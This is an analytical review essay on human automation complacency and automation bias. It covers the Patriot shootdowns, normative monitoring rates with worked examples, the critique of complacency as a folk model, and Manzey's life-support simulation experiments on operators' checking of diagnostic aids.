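Cummings drew on an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on aircraft icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, and a pilot coming in to land has little time to work out which kind is present. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

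Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the command display hurt performance more. This fits the idea that people follow recommendations without working through the problem themselves. A command lets the pilot skip that thinking, whereas a pilot who knows only that there is ice on the tail must still decide how to respond, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it should.

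But the experiment does not show whether pilots failed to search for contradictory information or disregarded it, the two behaviors in Cummings's definition. A pilot who handled the aircraft badly after wrong advice may not have noticed how it was responding, or may have noticed and trusted the display more. A drop in performance also does not prove bias. If an aid is usually right and pilots have only seconds to act, following it can be the best policy available, even though it sometimes leads to a worse result than having no aid.

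Cummings studied the problem in weapons control with her own experiment on redirecting missiles in flight to new targets. An operator may have only minutes to do this, which leaves little time to look for reasons against a computer's proposal. She advised against high levels of automation for decisions made under time pressure in changing conditions. She argued, then and again in 2006, that no algorithm can allow for everything that might happen, so the aid will sometimes be wrong, and an operator who has only been monitoring it will have trouble noticing. She accepted that less automation means more work, but thought the work would keep operators engaged in the decision.

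That may be right for some kinds of work. In Parasuraman's 1993 monitoring experiment, though, having other work to do made people miss the software's failures. Comparing several options for the same missile might keep an operator alert to a bad recommendation, but an unrelated task would probably have the opposite effect. Time pressure makes wrong advice more dangerous, but it also makes it harder to manage without any advice.

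### Two terms in one paper

In her 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings did not settle how it relates to complacency. She listed the two as separate drawbacks of automation, alongside the loss of skills and of situational awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Yet she described one finding of over-reliance as complacency. She also used a crash in which no computer had recommended anything as an example of automation bias.

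In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet approaching Miami noticed that the indicator light for the nose landing gear had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude, and tried to find out whether the landing gear or just the light had failed. One of them apparently pushed against a control column and released the altitude hold without realising it. The aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades, and about a hundred people died. The altimeters showed the descent, but nobody was watching them in the last few minutes.

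This fits Cummings's definition only if one treats the engaged autopilot as the accepted solution and the altimeter reading as contradictory information that nobody searched for. It is much simpler to say that another problem had taken all the crew's attention, so they stopped monitoring a system they assumed was working. The 1993 experiment produced complacency in a similar situation.

By 2006 Cummings was also using "automation bias" to mean trusting automation too much. The term now covered an attitude, a failure to look, and a failure to believe what one had seen. Such a broad term is useful for warning designers that people will go along with a faulty system, but less useful for finding out why they do.

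### The Patriot shootdowns

Writers on automation bias often cite two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that can identify and fire at incoming missiles and aircraft with very little human involvement. In March a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew of two, and in April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Cummings's 2004 paper, write that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that it was unreliable.

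This was automation bias only if the operators had contradictory information about those particular aircraft, or could have found some in time. Cummings herself wrote in 2006 that the displays were confusing and often incorrect, and that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. That left little time to look for contrary evidence, and the displays were a poor source of it.

The official findings on the two aircraft further weaken the case for bias. According to Aviation Week, US Central Command blamed the loss of the Tornado on its faulty transponder, which should have identified it as friendly when a radar queried it. The investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in what they took to be self-defence, within existing procedures and rules of engagement. An operator who had tried to verify the aircraft's identity electronically would probably have received no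 friendly reply and become more confident in the wrong identification. The finding that the crew fired in self-defence is also hard to reconcile with the ten-second veto, because it implies that they decided to fire rather than failed to stop the machine from firing.

Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, Central Command concluded, according to a 2004 Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. Asking another post for a second opinion would therefore not have helped much. If the batteries' radars and software made the same mistake, the three posts' judgments were hardly independent, but that would have been difficult to see at the time.

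Some evidence points the other way. A television reporter with a Patriot battery, also quoted in the AI Incident Database, compared the situation to a bad science fiction film in which the computer starts creating false targets. Operators who had seen this had good reason to distrust the system in general. But an operator who knows that the system produces false targets still can't tell from that whether the object now on the screen is a friendly jet, and waiting to find out could be fatal if it is a missile.

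Jovchevski and colleagues count a case as automation bias only if the contradictory evidence was accessible in practice, given the operator's workload and the system's design. They reject the label for the approval of AI-generated targets in Gaza to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify them. By that reasoning, their own example of the Patriot operators should not count unless someone can identify what the operators could have checked.

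The clearer failures occurred before either missile was launched. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the system. According to SpaceNews, the board also thought the Patriots had too much autonomy, and it blamed poor identification systems and an inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors. If another sensor showed a friendly aircraft, the operators may have had no way to see it.

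According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had trained operators for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. This is, if anything, a monitoring failure that the Army's own training produced. The underlying problem was not new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as calling it "not exactly a surprise" and wondering why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

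These findings fit what Parasuraman and Riley call "abuse", which is automating a task without due regard for the people left working with it, better than they fit complacency or automation bias. Some of the operators may have trusted the Patriot too much. To show that, an investigator would need to know what was on their screens in the last few seconds and whether any of it pointed to a friendly aircraft.

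## The objection that complacency is reasonable behaviour or an empty label, 2000 to 2008

An investigator who knew exactly what the Patriot operators could see and how often they looked at it would still need to know how often they should have looked. Complacency research had left the same question open. In 1993 Parasuraman's group counted the failures that people missed and took a low detection rate as a sign of complacency, without working out how much checking the task deserved. The psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this kind of inference in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Soon afterwards Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, and his co-authors argued more radically that "complacency" is just another name for the failure it is supposed to explain.

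### Missing a failure without being at fault

Most operators have several things to watch and can look at only one at a time. Checking a machine that hardly ever fails takes time away from the others, so a sensible operator will check it rarely and miss some failures that come and go between checks. Suppose an operator has good reason to look at a display once every thirty seconds, and a failure shows there for ten seconds before it clears. She will catch about a third of the failures even though she is doing nothing wrong.

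In the 1993 experiment, people using software with constant reliability caught about a third of its failures. That is a poor result if they should have been checking it every ten seconds, but a good one if every thirty seconds was about right. The group using software whose reliability varied caught 82%, which shows that people could have checked more often, but not that they should have. Settling that would require comparing what the second group gained on the automated task with anything they lost on the other two.

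Moray and Inagaki concluded that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator is complacent only if she checks less often than the normative rate, which is how often a well-informed, rational operator would check, given the system's reliability, the effort of checking and the consequences of error. In *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour* (2003), Moray called an operator who checks more often than the normative rate "sceptical" and one who checks at about that rate "eutactic", from a Greek word for "well ordered". Researchers have studied scepticism much less than complacency, probably because it harms the operator's other tasks instead of the monitoring. A controller who keeps rechecking a reliable computer won't miss its failures, but he may be slow to answer a pilot.

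Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame the word carries. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". This is true, but separate from the point about rates. If a badly placed display leads an operator to check too little, she is complacent by Moray's definition, but the designer is to blame.

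### A worked example

In this invented example, Ann and Ben work for different companies, and each uses an aid that reads handwritten order forms. The aid misreads one form in 500. Checking a form takes one minute and always catches any error. An uncaught error takes 200 minutes to fix at Ann's company and 2,000 at Ben's.

Skipping a check saves Ann one minute and loses her an average of 200/500 = 0.4 minutes, so skipping is reasonable. Ben also saves one minute by skipping, but he loses an average of 2,000/500 = 4 minutes, so he ought to check. Suppose neither checks anything, and the aid misreads the same form for both. They have behaved identically and missed the same error, but only Ben was complacent. If Ann had checked every form, she would have caught the error, but she would have been sceptical, because she would have spent 500 minutes to save 200.

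The break-even point is an error that loses 500 minutes. Ann should check nothing because her errors lose less than that, and Ben should check everything because his lose more. Each answer is all or nothing because every form in this example is equally risky, but in real cases the risk usually varies. Suppose that 50 of the 500 forms have unusually bad handwriting and that the misread form is always one of those. Ann would then lose 200/50 = 4 minutes on average for each of these 50 forms she didn't check, so she should check them and leave the other 450 alone. A supervisor who learned only that Ann checks a tenth of her forms could not tell whether she was well calibrated, because that depends on which tenth she checks.

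The example also assumes that Ann and Ben know the error rate, which real operators generally have to guess. Ben would be justified in skipping checks if the aid erred less than once in 2,000 forms. To be reasonably confident of that from experience alone, he would need to check about 6,000 forms in a row without finding an error, because an aid that errs once in 2,000 has about a 5% chance of such a run (0.9995^6000). Few people will check that many, and once Ben stops checking, he won't learn how often the aid is wrong until somebody complains.

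So the meaning of "well-informed" in the definition matters. If Ben's employer told him that the aid was nearly perfect, he checked too little for the true error rate but about the right amount for the rate he was given. "Complacent" might accurately describe his checking, but retraining him would be pointless when the employer could correct the figure.

A similar difficulty is whose losses to count. In the example, all the minutes belong to the company, but in a hospital the operator saves the time and the patient suffers the error. A radiologist who skips checks that aren't worth her own time may be rational and still check far too little. Whether behaviour is reasonable has to depend on everyone's losses, because otherwise the objection would excuse almost any neglect that harms someone else.

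### The sampling theorem as a norm

Moray and Inagaki used the sampling theorem, a result from communications engineering, as a general way to calculate the normative rate. The theorem states that reconstructing a signal from separate readings requires at least 2W readings per second, where W is the signal's bandwidth, or highest frequency, in cycles per second. If a needle's fastest movement is one full swing back and forth every ten seconds, a person tracking it must look at least every five seconds.

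The psychologist John Senders had applied this idea to people in the 1960s, and he, Elkind and colleagues reported on such work to NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966). In Senders's best-known experiment, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over thirty days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018), report that the best-fitting line for the students' glance rate was 0.05 + 2.44W per second, with a correlation of 0.98. The students looked at each dial somewhat more often than the theorem requires and looked most at the dials that moved fastest.

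The fit was much worse when Senders gave five other students six dials. Their glance rates followed the line 0.18 + 0.61W, where W is a dial's bandwidth. For the slowest dial, with a bandwidth of 0.03, the line gives 0.20 looks per second, but the theorem requires only 0.06. For the fastest, with a bandwidth of 0.48, the line gives 0.47 and the theorem requires 0.96. By Moray's definitions, the students were sceptical about the slowest dial and complacent about the fastest in the same session.

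Senders pointed out that a person who can see how fast a pointer is moving, as well as where it is, needs only half as many looks. The requirement for the fastest dial then drops from 0.96 to 0.48, which is almost exactly how often the students looked, so by this standard they were not complacent. Eisma and colleagues note that this can't explain why the students with four dials looked so much more often. But it does show how much a judgment of complacency can depend on what we assume people take in at a glance, even in a task as simple as watching dials.

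Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students, recording their eye movements while they watched seven 90-second videos. The overall pattern closely resembled Senders's, but the students did not look at the dials at regular intervals. Where they looked next depended on the angle and speed of the pointers, which is sensible because a pointer close to its limit is the one worth watching. The students' looking rates were also closer to the theorem's when the fast dials were in the middle of the display, where looking at them took less effort.

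Automation is even harder to fit into this scheme. The theorem gives the rate needed to follow every movement of a signal, but someone supervising an autopilot mostly wants to know whether it has failed. An autopilot may work for years and then fail in an instant, so it has no useful "highest frequency" to double. The theorem also doesn't account for the consequences of missing a change, so it requires equally frequent looks at the engine temperature and the cabin temperature if they change equally fast. Eisma and colleagues describe an alternative from the engineer Jaime Carbonell, in which the operator looks next at the instrument that is riskiest to ignore. The risk is the probability that the instrument has gone out of limits since the last look, multiplied by how serious the consequences would be if it has. This is close to what Ann and Ben should be doing, but it requires estimates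 of probability and severity that cockpits don't provide.

In a laboratory, researchers can supply the figures. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) builds such a model for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among them. Surprisingly, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Something similar can happen in the order-form example, where Ben should check every form whether the aid errs once in 500 or once in 1,000, because checking is worthwhile at either rate.

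When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to data from earlier experiments, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but improved over time. They thought this was inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor monitoring. If good automation gradually lulled people, their monitoring should have got worse, so the improvement looks more like learning. But the inefficiency was still a departure from the norm, and if it came from looking too seldom, Moray's definition would count it as complacency even if people were improving.

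### A folk model?

Dekker doubted that complacency deserved the proper definition Moray wanted to give it. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and David Woods mainly attacked methods for dividing work between people and machines. One of their targets was a framework by Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that includes complacency among the things to consider when evaluating a design. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel then made automation-induced complacency their main example of a "folk model", roughly a popular explanation that researchers have adopted without breaking it down into things they can measure.

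The critics objected partly that definitions of complacency only relabel it. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety reference, lists some of the phrases used to define the word, among them overconfidence, self-satisfaction, a low index of suspicion and loss of situation awareness. Substituting one of these for "complacency" doesn't help an investigator much, because self-satisfaction is no easier to find in a controller's behaviour than complacency. The explanation also tends to be circular, because the evidence that a crew were complacent is the missed warning that their complacency is supposed to explain.

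Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that folk models are immune to falsification, which is a bit too strong for complacency. Thackray and Touchstone predicted in their 1989 study that students with an aid would overlook more of the conflicts it missed than students without one, but the two groups found almost the same number. In a 1993 study, the effect disappeared when people had only one task. But Thackray and Touchstone's response to their earlier experiment with controllers gives the critics some support. They suggested, among other things, that the set-up had failed to make anyone complacent. Without a separate way to tell who is complacent, a researcher can say that after any negative result.

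The last charge was that people apply folk models to situations they were never meant for. A later example comes from British railways. Aerossurance reports that the Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents among track workers back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75%. In one near miss, outside Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back to their site after lunch without having the line blocked to trains. They had walked the other way without trouble and assumed they could do it again. Everyone in the team agreed that complacency was a factor. They weren't monitoring any automation, so this complacency can't be what Parasuraman's group measured. "They had got away with it once" is a better explanation than "complacency", because it identifies a belief and its source.

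Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, proposed replacing the word "complacency" with questions about how people perceive and tolerate risk. These questions at least distinguish a worker who did not realise that a train might come from one who did and took the chance. The two need different remedies, but a warning against complacency gives them the same advice.

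Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of human performance. In practice this is fairly close to Moray's approach, because his normative rate concerns looking rather than feelings. SKYbrary combines the two objections and takes them too far, arguing that nobody can establish that monitoring was defective because nobody can define the optimal rate. That may be true in a busy cockpit, but it isn't true of Ann and Ben, and it need not be true of a well-designed experiment. If nobody can know the right rate for a cockpit, neither an investigator nor the crew's defenders can show whether the crew checked enough.

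### The reply of 2008

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). The reply mostly defends the three concepts in its title and discusses complacency in connection with trust. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these states through behaviour, physiological recordings and questionnaires, supplemented by computational models. They insisted that the states are distinct from performance, so poor performance is not the only sign of them. They also thought the concepts were useful for diagnosis, since an operator with too much to do needs less work, while one who trusts a machine too much needs to see where it fails.

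The reply avoids the circularity wherever a study has measured checking separately from detection. If eye-tracking shows that the people who missed a failure had also looked less at the display, the looking and the miss are separate observations. They could have been unrelated, so the claim that people missed the failure because they looked too little could have turned out false. A large number of experiments doesn't help by itself, because every study that infers complacency from missed failures is circular in the same way.

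Trust can be measured with a questionnaire, independently of the error, but people may follow an aid that they rate poorly, as Skitka's students did. Trust might explain why someone checks less, but it can't replace evidence that they checked less.

The reply also leaves Moray's objection largely unanswered. If one person looked ten times and another twenty, a researcher can't tell from the counts which of them was right. Without a norm for how often to look, the researcher can say "she looked less" but not "she was complacent", and Dekker and Hollnagel could fairly ask what calling her complacent adds. The best answer is that it adds a judgement about what the task required, which is useful if somebody has worked that out.

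Dekker was not persuaded, and his 2015 article *The danger of losing situation awareness* applies the charge of circularity to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model. It cites an earlier warning by the psychologist John Flach that one can easily infer lost awareness from a bad response and then use that lost awareness to explain the same response. The charge is fair against the 2010 definition, which counts operators as complacent only if their performance suffers. It is weaker against experiments that directly record operators' checking, and strongest against accident reports, whose writers often have only the error as evidence.

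### Automation bias has the same problem

Neither objection is specific to monitoring. The case of Ann and Ben also applies if the aid recommends a decision instead of reading a form. A person who accepts a recommendation without looking for contrary evidence may save a minute each time and lose an average of 0.4 minutes to errors. Her policy is not biased, even though she will make a commission error about once in 500 cases.

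A person can reasonably follow an aid even after seeing evidence against it. Suppose, in another invented case, that one of two engines has failed and each is equally likely to be the one. An aid identifies the failed engine correctly 98% of the time, a gauge does so 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the aid is right and the gauge wrong (0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098) or the reverse (0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018). The aid is therefore right in about 84% of disagreements. A pilot who sees the contradiction and follows the aid is making the better choice, although she will shut down the working engine about one time in six. If the gauge were right 99.9% of the time, the aid would be right in only about 5% of disagreements, and following it would be a serious mistake.

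In Jovchevski and colleagues' "strong" automation bias, a person attends to contradictory evidence but follows the cue anyway. Like complacency, this kind of bias therefore needs a norm, but the norm concerns how much weight to give what one has seen rather than how often to look. The stakes also matter, as they did for the pilots who received the false fire warning.

Part of this objection does not apply to Skitka's experiment, because she told students that the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student who had read a gauge correctly and remembered this had no good reason to follow the aid when it disagreed with the gauge. But she did not set how much errors would count, or how much the time that checking took from the tracking task would count, so it is harder to say how often the students should have checked.

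"Automation bias" can also be a circular explanation, when it names the same errors it is supposed to explain. Skitka's comparison with students who had no aid avoids this, because it could have shown that the aid made no difference to what students missed. But it doesn't show how often the aided students looked at the gauges.

To answer both objections, an experimenter has to record how participants check the aid, including before it fails, when checking makes no difference to the score. She also has to fix the aid's reliability, the effort a check takes and the penalty for an error, and let participants know or learn them, so that she can compare their checking with a reasonable rate. For automation bias, she needs to know what contrary evidence each person opened, whether they took it in, and how much weight it deserved relative to the aid. Even then, a miss may have another cause. According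 to SKYbrary, detection depends on how clearly a signal stands out and how much evidence a person wants before acting, so someone can look at the right moment and still not respond. Few studies before 2008 recorded nearly this much, but *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) made a start by treating complacency as inappropriate checking of an aid, which can be observed whether or not the aid is wrong.

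## The case that the two share a cause, 2008 to 2012

Once researchers had a record of what people checked, they could ask whether complacency and automation bias have the same cause. The main proposal was that people who depend on an automated system come to give it less attention. They then miss its failures if their job is to monitor it, or accept its bad advice if their job is to make decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey made the fullest case for this explanation in their 2010 review, which drew heavily on experiments from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin.

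### Attention in monitoring

The 1993 monitoring experiment suggested that attention was involved, because people missed most of the software's failures only when they had other tasks to do. Eye movements are more direct evidence. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. They simulated "Free Flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would share in decisions that controllers now make. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lighter mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without an aid. The controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less.

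Researchers usually treat this as a finding about complacency. But the controllers were using a decision aid, and they missed a problem that it had failed to flag. Mosier and Skitka would call that an omission error, and therefore automation bias. Either term seems equally correct for errors of this kind.

Moving the automated display did not help people notice failures, which suggests that looking elsewhere was not the only reason they missed them. Parasuraman's group first tried putting the automated gauges in the centre of the screen. In 1997, Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman superimposed the automated task on the manual tracking task, so that people could hardly avoid looking at it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) mentions a similar result from a flight simulator, where pilots looked at the indicator for their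 flight computer's mode and still made an error about the mode.

Since eye-tracking can't detect people who look at a display without taking it in, the radar result probably understates how much inattention there was.

### The life-support experiments

Manzey's group wanted to know whether people who follow wrong advice have neglected the system in the same way. They used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system automatically keeps conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits, but occasionally a part such as a valve or a sensor fails. An alarm then comes on, an automated aid gives a diagnosis, and the operator has to send a repair order. If the order is for the wrong fault, the alarm stays red and the operator must control the affected part by hand until a correct repair is complete.

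The operator can check the aid's diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. This lets the computer log which readings the operator looked up and when. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random, roughly once or twice a minute.

The researchers worked out in advance which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis. In the later version of the task, the simplest faults required two readings and the harder ones three or four. For the most complicated faults, the operator also had to try two control actions and see how the system responded. The researchers scored operators on the share of these checks they made before sending a repair order.

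This partly meets Moray's demand for a norm. It defines a complete check but doesn't establish that one is worth the effort when the aid is nearly always right. The experimenters did tell participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses, so anyone who skipped a check was at least not following instructions.

In their 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave the aid to 24 people, and five of them (21%) followed its wrong diagnosis. These five had generally checked the aid less than those who caught the mistake. Earlier researchers had suspected that commission errors came from too little checking but had mostly recorded only the errors.

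Five people is a small number for a comparison. Poor understanding of the life-support system may also have made participants both less inclined to check the readings and less able to recognise a wrong diagnosis when they did. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly afterwards. This second objection applies less to that result, because the experimenters decided who received the training.

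### Two kinds of checking

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey made the aid fail in two ways. During a session with 14 faults, it raised no alarm for two and misdiagnosed the last fault. Of the 23 engineering students whose data they kept, 17 (74%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, and about 80% of those 17 had not checked everything they needed to.

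The students who later accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis were already checking less when the aid was working properly. Over the first nine faults, which it diagnosed correctly, they looked at 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for those who later rejected the wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence against the charge of circularity, since the researchers measured the poor checking before the error it is meant to explain. Only six students rejected the diagnosis, but the gap is large.

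The same experiment also produced evidence against a common cause. About half of the students saw the aid miss two faults during training, while the others were only warned that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults kept a closer watch during quiet periods, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. In the main session, 18% of them overlooked the first fault for which the aid raised no alarm, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly and were just as likely to accept the wrong one.

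An earlier experiment by the group had the opposite result. Wrong diagnoses from the aid during training made people check its later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them more watchful when it was silent. In the newer experiment, students who made one type of error were no more likely to make the other. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are "independent phenomena".

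That conclusion goes further than the data allow. A study of 23 people, 17 of whom made the commission error, could easily miss a moderate link between the two types of error. The training results are more convincing, but they are compatible with a single process that people apply separately to each function of a machine. A driver who learns that her navigation aid goes silent in tunnels may start watching for signs there but still believe every spoken instruction without checking it, because the instructions have never been wrong.

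The results count against complacency as a general state of mind towards a machine, which is roughly how Wiener had described it. A person in that state should have become more suspicious of the whole aid after seeing part of it fail. Most of the students had noticed at least one missed alarm before the wrong diagnosis appeared, and most of them accepted the diagnosis anyway.

### Wrong after a full check

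After the next experiment, insufficient checking seemed a less complete explanation. Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group diagnosed and repaired every fault by hand. The second had an aid that named the fault, the third had one that also listed what to do, and the fourth had one that carried out the repair once the operator confirmed it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong.

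Thirteen of the 14 people working without an aid identified this last fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis, and that share did not differ significantly with how much of the work the aid did. People with an aid still did better overall, averaging roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses out of 19, compared with 17.3 for those without one. This was because they got nearly all of the 18 earlier faults right, while people without an aid got about 91% right.

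Most participants had been fairly conscientious. On average, they made 93.5% of the checks they needed while the aid was working properly. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like learning than neglect. The clearest neglect was in the group whose aid carried out repairs. On the most complicated faults, they usually looked at the readings but tended to skip the control actions, which took more time.

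Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had left out a necessary check. The other 11 (61%) had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. In the previous experiment, about 20% of errors followed a full check. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the later experiment separated essential readings from merely useful ones.

People who caught the error slowed down when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis. Those who missed it made about as many checks, but went through the readings at the same speed as when the aid had been right.

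This suggests that they had not registered the conflict, since people who notice something odd usually stop to think about it. But someone who trusted the aid enough could have noticed a strange reading and quickly dismissed it. To tell which had happened, the researchers needed to know what people thought they had seen.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested 88 engineering students with the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical readings related to each other. The 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues reports the same experiment, so the two publications should not count as separate confirmations.

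Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower, and the fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but he accepted its diagnosis anyway and could not clearly explain why.

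Failures of recall were rare among those who rejected the diagnosis (4 out of 77), so the questions are unlikely to have been too hard. But someone who has just spotted a contradiction has good reason to remember it, so some difference in recall is likely even if everyone read the numbers equally carefully.

The three students who reported a standard nitrogen flow also gave the answer that fitted the aid's diagnosis. They may never have taken in the real figure, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis, like the pilots in the 1998 study who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. Asking straight away leaves less time for memory to change but can't rule it out.

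Another, more mundane possibility is that some students opened a reading without looking at it, which the log would not show. A student also had to enter a carbon dioxide figure and click on an icon, so he could have opened the nitrogen flow and spent most of the ten seconds looking at something else. Tracking the students' eyes as well as their clicks would have shown whether this happened.

### Three routes to a commission error

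Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that people can follow wrong advice by three routes. They may fail to check all the evidence against it. They may look without seeing, opening or fixating on the evidence but not taking in what it shows. Or they may discount the evidence, noticing it but giving it too little weight.

The failure to search that Cummings described is much the same as complacency in monitoring, since in both cases the operator does not look. Whether the aid offers advice affects what goes wrong afterwards, but not the lapse itself.

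Looking without seeing also fits complacency if complacency is a withdrawal of attention. The superimposed gauges and the pilots' mode errors show that something similar happens when people are only monitoring. But looking without seeing fits less well if complacency means checking too seldom, as Moray proposed, because these people made every check on the list. The case for a common cause therefore depends partly on changing the definition of complacency from how often people look to how much attention they give, which is harder to measure.

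Discounting does not fit either definition of complacency, because the student who knew the readings had made the checks and understood the results.

To judge how common discounting was in this experiment, it is better to look only at the students who could recall the readings they had checked. Of these 74 students, 73 rejected the aid's diagnosis and one accepted it. Discounting also accounted for one of the 11 errors, but that share is a less suitable measure because six of the students who made errors had skipped a check, and they might have believed the aid even if they had seen the contrary reading.

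That is strong evidence that discounting was rare in this task. But the task made discounting unusually difficult, because the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis and the students had spent hours learning what the readings meant. A shadow on a mammogram can support more than one conclusion, so someone reading it can much more easily decide that the software must be right.

### The integrated model of 2010

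Parasuraman and Manzey combined the two failures in one model. It begins with complacency potential, which here means a person's tendency to be less attentive towards a particular automated system. This tendency depends on features of the system, such as its level of automation, reliability and consistency, and on features of the person, such as their attitude to technology and confidence in their own abilities.

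Whether the tendency affects what someone does depends on the situation. An operator with nothing else to do may watch a trusted system closely anyway. When she has several tasks at once, she is more likely to shift her attention away from the one that seems to be running well without her. She may then look at fewer readings, or look less carefully, and she gradually loses track of what the system is doing.

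A lapse of attention usually has no consequences, because the automation is working. If the automation fails, a missing alert leads to an omission error and wrong advice leads to a commission error. In this part of the model, complacency is the lapse of attention, and the errors are its possible results.

Two feedback loops then change how she behaves the next time. In the first, she checks less, nothing bad happens, and she learns that checking less is safe. Her trust grows, so she checks even less. The more reliable the system, the longer this can continue. In the second, the automation fails and she notices, so she trusts it less and starts checking properly again.

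The first loop is hard to reconcile with the same review's definition of complacency, which requires performance to suffer. The loop depends on lapses that have no bad consequences, and by that definition they are not yet complacency.

Reichenbach and colleagues tested both loops in the experiment with 88 students. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well as at the end. Only two of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before. The difference is statistically significant, but it would not have been if one more student in the first group had accepted it.

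In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had seen an early failure made 97.4% of the necessary checks, and the others made 92.0%. Trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but checking stayed high throughout. This is encouraging for training. It also means that trust can't be the only thing that controls checking, because the students kept checking after they trusted the aid again.

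The evidence for the first loop is much weaker. Students who had not seen the aid fail trusted it more as the session went on, but the share of necessary checks they made did not fall significantly. Six out of 22 of these students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three out of 22 accepted it after 20. The loop should produce the opposite result, although the numbers are too small for the difference to mean much.

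Manzey and colleagues nevertheless write that both loops determined how much people checked and how likely they were to err. Their results support this only for the second loop. They point out that such habits usually develop over months or years, which a laboratory has to compress into a few hours. That is a fair reason not to abandon the first loop, which explains how people become complacent, but these experiments give it little direct support.

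Parasuraman and Manzey claimed that complacency and automation bias are "different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena", and that attention is behind many forms of automation bias but not all of them. They did not try to bring every case of automation bias into the model, which leaves out discounting. The two terms are not synonyms, because somebody who pays full attention can still have automation bias.

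### How much the experiments can support

In the four life-support experiments, an aid gave 177 people a wrong diagnosis, and 51 accepted it. That is a reasonable total, but the conclusions about causes rest on much smaller numbers, and the evidence about what people took in comes from the five students who erred after a full check. The error rate also ranged from 12.5% to 74% across the experiments, although the task was nearly the same each time. Seeing the aid fail beforehand explains some of the variation but not all, since the highest rate came from the experiment in which the aid had already missed two faults. Until the rest is explained, the proportions for each route to error should not be applied to other jobs.

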